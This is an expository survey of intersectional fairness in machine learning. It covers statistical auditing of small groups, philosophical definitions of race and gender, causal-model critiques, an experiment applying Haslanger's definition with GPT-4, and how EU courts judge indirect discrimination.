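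When an auditor has only a few people from each group, a model that is equally accurate for everyone can appear to have large differences in accuracy between groups. The auditor could divide the number of correct predictions in each group by the number of members, which gives a *point estimate*, a single figure with no allowance for chance. Suppose that the model is right 70% of the time for everyone, and that the auditor has five people from each of 2,592 groups. By chance alone, the model will be right for two people or fewer in about 420 groups, and for all five in about 440.

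### Weighting groups by size

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by giving them less weight. For each group, let α be its share of the population and β the gap between its rate of yeses and the rate for the population as a whole. They require that

α × β ≤ γ

for every group, where γ is a tolerance that someone has to choose. They define a similar condition for false positive rates.

Their reason is that the product α × β is easier to estimate than β alone. The product is the share of the population that is in the group and gets a yes, minus what that share would be if membership made no difference. Both are shares of the whole population, so an auditor can use the whole sample to estimate them. With 10,000 people, the auditor can estimate the product to within about one percentage point for a group of any size. To estimate β alone, the auditor can use only the group's own members.

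But the weighting also removes most of a small group's protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, the condition permits these gaps:

| Group's share of the population | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 2% | 50 percentage points |
| 1% or less | any gap at all |

A gap can't exceed 100 points, so a group with less than 1% of the population meets the condition no matter how the model treats it. The average group in the European example has 0.04% of the population. Gohar and Cheng (2023) make the same criticism in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*. They also cite the philosopher Youjin Kong's argument that researchers who restrict the groups to those they can handle efficiently repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent.

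Small groups get some indirect protection, because groups that each meet the condition can violate it when combined. Suppose that half of the population gets a yes, but nobody does in ten separate groups that each make up 0.5% of the population. Each group meets the condition by itself, since 0.005 × 0.5 is only 0.0025. Together they make up 5%, and 0.05 × 0.5 is 0.025, which violates it. This helps only if the auditor tests the combined group, and it doesn't protect a small group that is the only one the model disadvantages.

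Himmelreich and colleagues add that the weighting creates a perverse incentive. In practice, α comes from the developer's data. If a group makes up 7% of a dataset and its rate of yeses is 20 points below average, the weighted gap is 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.014, which is over the tolerance. The developer could bring the figure below 0.008 and pass by discarding half of that group's records, or by never collecting them, without changing how the model treats the group.

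### Searching for mistreated groups

A computer can easily go through 2,592 groups one at a time, and the obstacle there is a shortage of data. But Kearns and colleagues want to protect far larger collections of groups, such as every group that a *linear threshold* can define. Each such group is defined by assigning a weight to each protected attribute and including everyone whose weighted total exceeds a cutoff. Varying the weights produces more groups than anyone could list.

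They proved that auditing such a collection is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts better than guessing whenever the collection contains a rule that does so by a clear margin. Suppose the classifier gives a yes to half of the population, but to 90% of a group that makes up 20% of the population. Everyone else then gets a yes 40% of the time. Predicting "yes" for members of the group and "no" for everyone else would match the classifier's decisions 66% of the time. Conversely, if the classifier gives out equal numbers of yeses and noes, any rule that predicts its decisions better than guessing identifies a group with an unusual rate of yeses.

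A fast method for finding mistreated groups would therefore also be a fast method for learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method is fast on every dataset for groups defined by linear thresholds or by simple "and" combinations such as "older and Roma and female".

This worst-case result does not rule out success on real data. Programmers routinely learn useful rules with methods that have no worst-case guarantee, and an auditor can use the same methods. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a Learner proposes a classifier and an Auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the game penalizes the Learner for it in later rounds. They ran the game for thousands of rounds on records of 1,994 US communities. The Learner predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, and the Auditor searched for gaps in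 false positive rates among groups defined by 18 attributes, most of them racial.

Predicting "low crime" everywhere would be wrong for about 30% of the communities. The game produced a range of more accurate classifiers. At one end, the error was 12% and the largest weighted gap was 0.025. At the other, the error was 21% and the Auditor found no gap.

The experiment shows that the search is practical, but an Auditor that relies on simple regression may miss a group that a better method would find. The records also describe communities, so a "group" was a set of places with a similar racial make-up rather than a set of people like Crenshaw's plaintiffs. The weighting still applied, so very small groups counted for little in the Auditor's search.

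### The optimist's test and the pessimist's test

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three desiderata for a solution:

- *Minimal justice*: every group gets some protection, however small it is.
- *Consistent conceptualization*: fairness means the same thing for small groups as for large ones.
- *Incentive compatibility*: developers do not benefit from having less data about a group.

Weighting by size fails all three, since the permitted gap grows as the group shrinks, until it permits everything.

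Their own proposal uses simple hypothesis tests to check whether the model's accuracy for each group reaches a shared minimum, *a*. When a group is small, there is often too little data to tell, so someone has to choose what to presume. An optimist presumes that the model is accurate enough until there is evidence otherwise, and a pessimist presumes that it isn't.

Suppose the model is right about *k* of a group's *n* members. If its real accuracy were exactly *a*, the chance of a result as low as this would be

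P(X ≤ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *a*ⁱ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. At the usual 5% level, the model fails the optimist's test if this chance is below 5%. It passes the pessimist's test only if P(X ≥ *k*), the chance of a result as high as this, is below 5%.

Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate on a group of 25 people. If it gets 14 of them right, its observed accuracy is only 56%. But a model with a true accuracy of 70% would do that badly or worse about 10% of the time, so the optimist would still accept it. If it gets 20 right, its observed accuracy is 80%. But a model with a true accuracy of only 70% would do that well or better about 19% of the time, so the pessimist would still not accept it.

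| Group size | Correct answers that satisfy the optimist | Correct answers that satisfy the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (40%) | impossible |
| 25 | 14 (56%) | 22 (88%) |
| 100 | 62 (62%) | 78 (78%) |
| 1,000 | 676 (67.6%) | 725 (72.5%) |

With 25 people, both tests are often wrong. A model whose real accuracy is 60% will pass the optimist's test 73% of the time, and one whose real accuracy is 80% will fail the pessimist's test 77% of the time.

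Both tests hold every group to the same standard, as consistent conceptualization requires. The optimist's test does badly on the other two desiderata. A model can't fail the test on a group of one or two people, even if it is wrong about everyone in the group, and a developer can improve a poor model's chances of passing by collecting less data.

The pessimist's test reverses that incentive, because a developer with a good model needs data on more people to pass. The test never passes a model merely because a group is tiny, but even a perfect model would fail it on a group of fewer than nine people. If the alternative to the model is a worse decision by an official, blocking the model may hurt the people the test is meant to protect. The test would also block nearly every model if it were applied to every group at once. A model with a true accuracy of 90% for all 2,592 groups would still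 fail on about 600 of them if the auditor had data on 25 people from each.

### Enough accuracy or equal accuracy

The tests also change the definition of fairness from equality between groups, which the criteria in the COMPAS dispute require, to a minimum standard for each group. A model that is right 95% of the time for white men and 71% of the time for older Roma women meets a minimum of 70%, but the women could still object that it is wrong far more often for them than for white men.

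However, a minimum is easier to combine with other requirements than equality is. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, the model failed equalized odds because its false positive rates were 20% and 5%. If the law instead required a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of at least 80%, and a false positive rate of at most 20%, the model would comply for both groups. But people in the first group who won't reoffend would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, which is the kind of disparity that ProPublica objected to.

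A minimum also gives developers no reason to make the model worse for the best-served group just to close a gap. But its usefulness depends on the number chosen. A minimum accuracy of 70% means little in a group where 70% of people do not have the outcome, because a model that always predicts "no" meets it.

*Max-min fairness*, which Gohar and Cheng trace to the philosopher John Rawls, lies somewhere in between. It permits inequality but requires developers to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. To check the intersectional form, auditors compare the worst-off group with the best-off one, so they again need reliable figures for the smallest groups.

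### Getting more out of small samples

Foulds and colleagues try to learn more about each small group by using data on related groups. Under their measure of unfairness, *differential fairness*, a model is ε-differentially fair if the ratio between two groups' chances of getting the same result lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every pair of groups and every result. An ε of zero means equal chances, and 0.223 corresponds to a ratio of 80%, below which US regulators see evidence of discrimination. Small groups count as much as large ones in this measure, so reliable estimates matter even more than they do when groups are weighted by size.

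Foulds and colleagues estimate each group's rate with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values. Their *hierarchical* model first predicts a group's rate from its separate attributes, such as being a woman and being foreign-born. It then adjusts that prediction as far as the group's own data justify. The estimate for a group of 5,000 people will depend mostly on that group's data, while the estimate for a group of five will stay close to the prediction.

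One experiment used only 1% of the census data and compared the resulting estimates of ε with those from the full dataset. Estimates from raw counts were off by 2.1 on average, and those from the hierarchical model by 0.34. Since ε is the logarithm of a ratio, these errors mean getting the ratio wrong by factors of about eight and about 1.4. On 1% of the COMPAS data, the hierarchical model reduced the error less, from 0.54 to 0.39, while an ordinary Bayesian regression reduced it to 0.21.

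The method predicts the result for a small group by adding up the effects of its separate attributes, but Crenshaw argued that how employers treat black women may not be the sum of how they treat women and how they treat black people. In the example where only black men and white women get a yes, neither race nor sex has any effect by itself, so the starting prediction for black women is 50%. Enough data would correct this, but with only a few black women in the sample, the estimate could stay well above the true figure of zero. The method therefore relies most on the single-axis assumption for the groups with the least evidence to check it.

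Some groups had also been merged into "other" before the analysis began. Foulds and colleagues used versions of the data that counted Native Americans this way, and in the COMPAS data Asian defendants too, because there were so few of them. They expect that separate categories would have made their methods look better by comparison.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equality as the standard and adjust the test to the size of the group. They start from the hypothesis that a group's rate of yeses equals everyone else's, and count the yeses and noes inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a *Wald test*, which compares the observed gap in rates with how much such gaps usually vary between samples. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian simulation to produce many plausible values of the gap, and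 report a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

This lets them calculate how large a group must be for the test to detect a disadvantage. If 30% of the population is rejected, a group of ten needs at least six rejections. If half is rejected, it needs at least nine. If 90% is rejected, the test can't detect a disadvantage even in a group of 34 people who are all rejected.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap above ten percentage points. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and census data. For one small COMPAS group, the common rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while their test found none in any of them. For one large census group, their test found a violation that the common rule missed because the gap was below ten points.

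The second result is a clear improvement. The first result is less reassuring, because a test that can hardly detect anything in a small group will also give the same answer every time. They also report that no single cutoff on Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap separates the true violations from the rest, but they used their own test to decide which violations were true.

Their test is in effect an optimist's test for equality, and it has the same incentive problem, since a developer with less data is less likely to be caught. A pessimist would instead make the developer prove that the gap is smaller than some permitted margin, which would be almost impossible for tiny groups. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 2,592 groups at the 5% level should expect up to about 130 of them even if the model treats everyone equally. Demanding stronger evidence in each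 test would reduce the false alarms but make real mistreatment of small groups even harder to detect.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) extends these tests to model training. It scores each group by its *significant excess*, the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval around the gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 20 points scores 5 if its interval runs from 5 to 35, but zero if the interval runs from −10 to 50. The paper's training method, SAFER, puts little pressure on the model to close gaps that may be noise. Older methods try to close them anyway and lose accuracy without benefit. In experiments with many sparse groups, SAFER balanced fairness and accuracy better than those methods. But a score of zero can mean either that the model treats a group equally or that the group is too small to tell.

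### Small cells and structures of power

Some scholars would object that this misses the point of intersectionality. The legal scholar Khiara Bridges, in *Intersectionality*, quotes a definition that covers how social practices, institutions, ideologies and individual lives interact to distribute power. On this view, understanding what happened to black women at General Motors requires the company's history as well as its employee counts. The company had excluded them for years and then laid people off by seniority, so an apparently neutral rule excluded them again. An auditor who compared layoff rates might notice the result but would not learn what caused it. A face recognition system could have equal error rates for every group and still be oppressive if the police used it mainly to watch one of them.

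The objection is right that no test of this kind can establish that a system is just, but the tests can still be useful to people who care about power. The plaintiffs in Crenshaw's cases needed numbers to show that they had been harmed, and they lost partly because the courts would not let them count in the right way. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Companies could hardly dismiss the difference as noise, because darker-skinned women were not a tiny minority of the 1,270 faces the researchers had assembled.

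Their study also suggests a use for the structural view. Someone who knows how a society has treated its members has reasons to test some groups before others, and can find enough people from those groups. Testing a dozen groups with enough people in each produces fewer false alarms than testing 2,592 groups with too few. But a group that nobody thought of gets no protection, and Kong's complaint about gerrymandering applies to whoever chooses the groups.

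## Can race and gender be coded as social theorists define them?

Every comparison in the COMPAS dispute relied on race labels that ProPublica got from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton et al., 2020) reports that Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, did not know how the office had classified people. Police records can take race from what people say about themselves, older documents or an officer's impression, and the race recorded for a person can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

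Better record-keeping would solve part of the problem of coding race and gender. But many social theorists think race and gender are positions in a social hierarchy. On this view, a computer couldn't determine a person's race or gender from facts about that person alone. It would also need to know how the person's society treats people who look like them.

### Haslanger's definition of "woman"

According to Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, someone is a woman if and only if she meets three conditions:

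1. People regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. The dominant ideology of her society treats those features as a reason for her to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate.
3. Meeting the first two conditions contributes to her systematic subordination in at least one respect, such as her legal or economic position.

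Haslanger defines a man as someone whom society privileges because of presumed male features. She defines races similarly. A group is "racialized" if people take its members' bodies as evidence of ancestry from some region and society ranks them accordingly. Americans once racialized the Irish and Italians but no longer do.

Haslanger wanted concepts that would help people fight injustice. Feminists need to identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females, but females across history seem to share no social role or psychology. Her definition of "woman" requires only a kind of subordinate position, and what that position involves can vary from China in the 1790s to the United States in the 1990s. A woman can also be privileged overall, since she need only be subordinated in one respect.

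A female who suffered no disadvantage because of her sex would not be a woman in this sense. Haslanger doubts that there are many such people, and she accepts the consequence because the category is meant for feminist work on oppression. She hopes that one day there will be no more women, though there will still be females.

Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and inclusion*, objects that the definition also leaves out many trans women. She describes four situations:

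1. A trans woman does not present publicly as a woman, and people see her as a man.
2. She presents as a woman, but people see her as a man who is pretending.
3. She presents as a woman, and people accept this because they think she has female bodily features.
4. She presents as a woman, and people accept this whatever they think about her body, as is common in trans communities.

On Haslanger's account, a trans woman functions as a woman only in the third situation, and only if she is subordinated because of how people perceive her body. If she is rarely in that situation, she is not a woman at all on this account. Haslanger could set aside non-oppressed females because they were not the people feminism most needed to help, but that reason doesn't apply to trans women, who are often severely oppressed.

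Jenkins starts from the premise that trans women are women. The philosopher Alex Byrne would reject it because he holds that women are simply adult human females. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* also describes Robin Dembroff's reply that "woman" has several meanings, including different ones in law and the media.

Jenkins proposes two concepts of "woman", one for a social class and one for an identity, and treats them as equally important. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini combines them in a rule that resembles computer code: a person's gender is their gender identity if they have one, and otherwise depends on their social position. People can state their gender identity on a form, but their social position is much harder to record.

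Suppose a bank wanted to check its lending model for unfairness to women in Haslanger's sense. It could estimate whom people perceive as female and use surveys to learn what the society expects of them. For the third condition, it would have to know whether each applicant's perceived sex had contributed to some disadvantage in her life, and loan records don't contain that information. The audit would also be partly circular, because being refused a loan for one's perceived sex is a form of subordination, so the bank might need the audit's result to decide who belonged in the group. And because Haslanger defines women as subordinate and men as privileged, some inequality between the groups is guaranteed before the model makes any prediction.

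None of this makes the definition less useful for explaining oppression, and Haslanger says that other purposes may require other definitions. An auditor could use the first condition to assign people to groups and the other two to explain why those groups deserve protection. If Haslanger is right that few females escape subordination, this method would rarely misclassify anyone by her definition.

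### Race as more than one variable

Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers make a similar mistake about race when they treat it as a fixed attribute of a person. They regard it as a relation between groups that institutions such as the census, the courts and the police have helped to create. They also borrow a list of its dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth, including these:

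| Dimension | How researchers measure it | What it may help them study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, political mobilization |
| Self-classification | The box people tick on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | An interviewer's classification | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | A question about what race others take them to be | Perceived discrimination |
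| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and similar features | Discrimination, segregation |

The choice of how to measure race can change a study's results. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson that used five measures of race to predict social inequality in the United States and got different results from each. A person's race may even depend on the outcome being studied. Saperstein and Penner found that Americans' recorded race sometimes changed after events such as going to prison, although critics attribute this to measurement error.

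This part of the structural view is fairly easy to implement. An auditor studying police stops should use the race officers perceive, and one studying voting should ask people how they identify. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible, although combining them would leave fewer people in each group.

The fairness criteria are harder to reconcile with the structural view. Equalized odds and the other criteria that require equality between groups give the same result if someone swaps the labels "black" and "white" throughout the data. On the structural view, race is a hierarchy, and a burden on the group at the bottom does not mean the same as an equal burden on the group at the top. A programmer could easily give errors about one group more weight, but someone would have to choose the weight, and the formula would still not describe the institutions that produced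 the data.

Hanna and colleagues would often begin with those institutions. They cite a study by Rashida Richardson and others of thirteen places that used predictive policing. In nine, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The researchers could learn this without computing any statistic about the systems' predictions.

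### Sex as a variable in a causal model

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that causal models still treat sex as an isolated trait, even though these models represent how social facts produce the data and so may seem better suited to a structural view.

Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, represents the case with two equations:

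*D* = *f*(*S*) and *A* = *g*(*S*, *D*).

Here *S* is the applicant's sex, *D* the department and *A* the admission decision. Sex can affect admission directly, through *g*, or indirectly, by affecting the choice of department. To find the direct effect, an analyst holds the department fixed, changes the sex and sees whether the decision changes. For example, everyone might apply to the mathematics department, first with "male" on the form and then with "female". Pearl interprets the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

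The method assumes *modularity*, which means that each equation describes a separate mechanism and that one could change without the other. If women began to choose departments the way men do, *f* would change and *g* would stay the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show what is wrong with this. Suppose a diagram has one arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes in papal infallibility". If the arrows were modular, every Catholic could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it does now and have all its other effects. But Catholic practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, or, in philosophers' terms, they *constitute* it, rather than being effects of a separate trait.

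Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex is a social status, and that part of being male or female in our society is that people associate mathematics with men, steer boys towards it and expect fewer women to apply. On their view, an analyst who keeps "sex" in the model but supposes that none of this happens is no longer studying the category that people worry about.

They also make a moral argument by comparing sex with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the decision lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools and families had steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics for generations, the same decision would be far more serious. The direct effect of sex therefore matters morally because of the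 indirect effects, which the analyst has removed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose *constitutive diagrams*, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. People could use such a diagram to debate which ways of acting on the category are wrong, and to ask how the category's meaning would change if one of those practices changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't provide a procedure for computing anything from the diagrams.

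The economist James Heckman and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright had earlier criticized modularity, doubting that the mechanisms in some systems could be changed separately. Pearl had replied that a theorist can describe an intervention without any physical means of carrying it out. Clark and Madelyn Glymour similarly defend treating race and sex as causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that their objection is not about practical difficulty. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties, so we can't learn about water by studying it.

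Another defence divides race into parts. Sen and Wasow describe it as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can manipulate. For example, an experimenter can send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races. According to Hanna and colleagues, Kohler-Hausmann doubts that such studies isolate an effect of race but grants that they can sometimes provide evidence for an ethical judgment.

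The objection matters more when the imagined change is larger. If one applicant's form says "female" instead of "male", the admissions committee's idea of women doesn't change, so neither does *g*. An auditor can run that test and learn whether the committee treats otherwise identical files differently. But if women had applied to study mathematics as often as men for twenty years, the committee would probably think differently about female mathematicians. Then *g* would have changed along with *f*, and the new *g* could not be estimated from today's data. A defender of causal models could add variables for past applications and present attitudes. That would account for one slowly influencing the other, but would not answer the claim that the pattern of applications is part of what sex is.

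A test of counterfactual fairness, in which an analyst imagines the same person in another group, often involves changing more than the group label. The analyst has to decide whether a black defendant's counterpart, imagined as white, also has a different neighbourhood, school and history with the police, since the software can compute either version. If only the label changes, a model that doesn't use the label as an input passes automatically. If the rest changes too, it is hard to say in what sense the two are the same person.

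### Using racial categories or ignoring them

Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that designers face a dilemma over whether to use racial categories. A system that ignores race will learn from data shaped by segregation and reproduce the inequality in it, and without racial statistics, nobody can measure the result. But a system that uses racial categories, even to correct an injustice, risks *reifying* them, that is, treating a product of social practices as though it were a natural feature of people.

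Racial categories have changed over American history. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was not white, even though he was Caucasian. The civil rights laws of the 1960s relied on categories that earlier laws had used for segregation, because the government could not enforce the new laws without counting the people they protected.

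Classifying people can change the groups they belong to, which philosophers call a *looping effect*. Podosky's *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?* describes looping effects as feedback between how people classify one another and the social categories themselves. A redefinition can promote justice only if people can deliberately spread it, use it to change an existing category, get others to adopt it for the right reasons, and do all this without harmful consequences. Looping effects can be useful as well as dangerous, because a better classification might improve the category.

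Of the two risks in Benthall and Haynes's dilemma, missing racial disparities seems more serious for an auditor than reinforcing racial categories. ProPublica could not have found the gap in error rates without the sheriff's racial labels. Benthall and Haynes make a historical case that racial classification sustains racial categories, but they don't estimate how much one more database column contributes. As an easy precaution, they suggest recording who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. Anyone who used the data would then see "a deputy classified this person as black during an arrest in 2013" instead of "black".

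Their main proposal is to let a computer find groups that segregation has created, without using racial labels. The usual measure of segregation between neighbourhoods needs such labels from the start:

*D* = ½ Σ |*wᵢ*/*W* − *bᵢ*/*B*|,

where *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the numbers of white and black residents in neighbourhood *i*, and *W* and *B* are the totals for the city. If one of two neighbourhoods has 80% of the white residents and 20% of the black residents, *D* is 0.6. It would be 0 if both groups were spread in the same way and 1 if they never shared a neighbourhood.

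Benthall and Haynes would instead describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features about appearance, social class and national origin. The computer adds up the lists for each neighbourhood and puts the totals on a common scale. *Principal component analysis*, a standard technique, then finds the combination of features on which the neighbourhoods differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cutoff divides people into groups that a fairness criterion can use in place of races.

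Suppose that 90% of people in one neighbourhood have dark skin, 70% are poor and 20% are foreign-born, and that in another the figures are 10%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 80, 40 and 0 points, so the computer gives skin colour a weight of 2, poverty 1 and birthplace 0. A dark-skinned person scores 3 if poor and 2 if not, while a light-skinned person scores 1 if poor and 0 if not. A cutoff of 1.5 therefore separates people by skin colour. But if the neighbourhoods differed by 20 points in skin colour and 80 in poverty, poverty would have four times the weight of skin colour, and the same method would separate people by poverty.

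A second version uses social networks. It adds up the features of each pair of connected people and looks for the combination of features on which the pairs differ most.

Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested either version. They acknowledge that the groups may not match recognized races, but they think a mismatch could reveal an unnoticed form of segregation. That would be a useful discovery, but an auditor would still not know whether a lender mistreats black applicants.

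Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this account of the problem but reject the proposed solution. People discriminate by race as they understand it, so replacing race with something similar avoids the problem. Groups based on housing may also be a poor guide to race in the courts or at work. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, just as customers of genetic ancestry companies interpret their results as evidence of race despite scientists' warnings. The method also requires data on everyone's appearance, class and origins, which is more to collect than their race alone.

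### Asking a language model to apply the definition

A programmer can also give a large language model the definition in English, describe a person and ask whether the definition applies, without turning the definition into variables. *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) tries this with Haslanger's definition of "woman".

Allen took 100 people's entries from Wikidata, an online database that volunteers edit. Wikidata listed 50 of them as female or as trans women, and the other 50 as male, non-binary or trans men. Allen gave GPT-4 the summary from each person's Wikipedia page, together with one of three definitions of "woman". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a woman as an adult female human being. The definition in Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, refers to adults who identify as women. The third definition was Haslanger's.

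The model worked in two steps. First, Allen told it to use only the definition and to argue that the person was a woman. Then it received its own argument and had to answer "positive" or "negative", with "negative" if there was not enough information to be sure. Allen ran the experiment on 20 and 21 October 2023 and compared the answers with Wikidata's labels:

| Definition | Accepted, of 50 listed as women | Accepted, of 50 others | Cohen's kappa |
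|---|---|---|---|
| *Oxford English Dictionary* | 48 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Haslanger | 48 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Homosaurus | 50 | 2 | 0.96 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of answers that agree and *e* is the share expected to agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). Wikidata listed half of the people as women, so *e* is 0.5. With Haslanger's definition, 97 of 100 answers agreed, so kappa is 0.47/0.5, or 0.94. The best and worst definitions differ by only two answers.

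Allen also tested three definitions of "planet", with kappas in the same range, and concludes that the method classifies well and can expose problems in definitions or data. The errors give some support to this conclusion, since Allen judged the model right and Wikidata wrong in 12 of the 18 across both concepts. For example, under all three definitions of "woman", the model classified a voice actress as a woman when Wikidata had not, and her Wikipedia summary referred to her as "her".

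But the published figures don't show that GPT-4 applied Haslanger's concept, a point Allen doesn't make. The answer key was Wikidata's ordinary gender label, which doesn't record whether someone is subordinated. A model could ignore Haslanger's second and third conditions, look for words like "she" and "actress", and get nearly every answer right. The three definitions concern biology, social position and identity, yet GPT-4 gave almost the same answers with each, as we would expect if it had relied on the everyday meaning of "woman" throughout.

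The instruction about missing information makes this more likely. Short biographies seldom include whether someone's perceived sex has held her back, so strictly following the instruction would have meant rejecting most of the 50 women. If the model had rejected all 100 people, kappa would have been zero. GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 women. Its answers may have relied on the assumption, which Haslanger more or less makes, that nearly everyone perceived as female is subordinate in some respect. That assumption would justify the answers, but it is a claim about society that isn't in the definition, and Allen had told the model to use only the definition. Allen's analysis covers the errors, so it doesn't settle how the model justified accepting the 48 women.

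One of the two women the model rejected was Waltraud Klasnic, an Austrian politician who governed the state of Styria from 1996 to 2005. Its output treated her high office as a sign that she met the second condition, which gets the condition backwards. The output then noted that the summary did not mention her bodily features or say whether she had been systematically subordinated because of her gender, and the model answered "negative". Allen counted this as an error and pointed out that the model had overlooked "née" and the feminine title "Landeshauptfrau".

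Those words show that people regard Klasnic as female, which is good evidence for the first condition, but they are no evidence that her sex has disadvantaged her. Despite the mistake about the second condition, withholding judgment was arguably the right answer under the definition and the instructions. The scoring penalized the model in one of the few cases where it had visibly considered subordination.

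Allen and Groth later reported good results with seven language models on the related task of checking how knowledge databases classify things. But a more capable model would not fix the test of Haslanger's definition, because the better it applied her concept, the more its answers might differ from Wikidata's.

A more informative experiment would use cases that the definitions classify differently. The model could read two versions of a woman's life, one in which she is denied a promotion because of her perceived sex and one in which her perceived sex never affects how anyone treats her. The dictionary's definition classifies her the same way in both versions, while Haslanger's may not. Jenkins's second and fourth situations would distinguish Haslanger's definition from one based on identity. Replacing "woman" with an invented word would make it harder for the model to rely on the ordinary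 meaning. People would have to produce the answer key by applying each definition to the stories themselves.

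## Can the law's idea of discrimination be turned into a metric?

After deciding how to record race and sex, auditors must decide which differences between groups amount to discrimination. Courts have been deciding that for decades, so a developer might hope to copy the answer from the law. In European Union law, *direct discrimination* is worse treatment because of a protected attribute, as when an employer advertises that it won't hire immigrants. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. American lawyers call a similar idea *disparate impact*. Few models use race or sex openly, so most disputes about models will concern indirect discrimination.

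These definitions contain no numbers. The EU's directives are general partly so that member states can adapt them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that they are also general because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, who suffers it and the country's history. A judge can weigh these factors after hearing the evidence, but a developer needs a list of groups, a formula and a cutoff before anyone has complained.

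### How European courts decide

Wachter and colleagues examined discrimination rulings by the European Court of Justice and national courts and found that judges settle the main questions case by case.

Judges first need to identify the group the rule disadvantages, which depends on how widely the rule applies. In one case the Court rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule applied to all of Germany. In another, a court accepted figures for Bavaria alone because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. The reach of an online job advertisement is much less clear. If Amazon uses software to fill a post, the relevant population could be everyone who might have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied or everyone who was qualified.

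The Court has also refused to consider attributes in combination. David Parris's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if they had formed a civil partnership before Parris turned 60, but civil partnerships became legal only after that. He argued that the rule harmed gay men of his age. The Court replied that a rule that doesn't discriminate by age or by sexual orientation can't discriminate by the two together, much as the court in Missouri had told the women who sued General Motors.

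Judges need a comparison group in a similar situation. They have had to decide whether clinical therapists do the same work as pharmacists, and whether a foreign law degree is comparable to a German one. When a Danish lender asked borrowers from outside the EU for extra identification, the Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth doesn't establish ethnic origin. But a Swedish court accepted that a job's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, and didn't require a particular ethnic group to be named.

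The threshold is usually a phrase such as "considerably more women than men". In the few cases with figures, the Court found indirect discrimination likely when women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected. One of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court considered a British rule that required two years' service before workers could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified. The Court decided this gap was too small, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it lasted for years.

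Even a large disparity is lawful if the rule that causes it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. The Swedish employer won on this ground. Judges also sometimes need no statistics to recognize a disadvantage. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court could see that this disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

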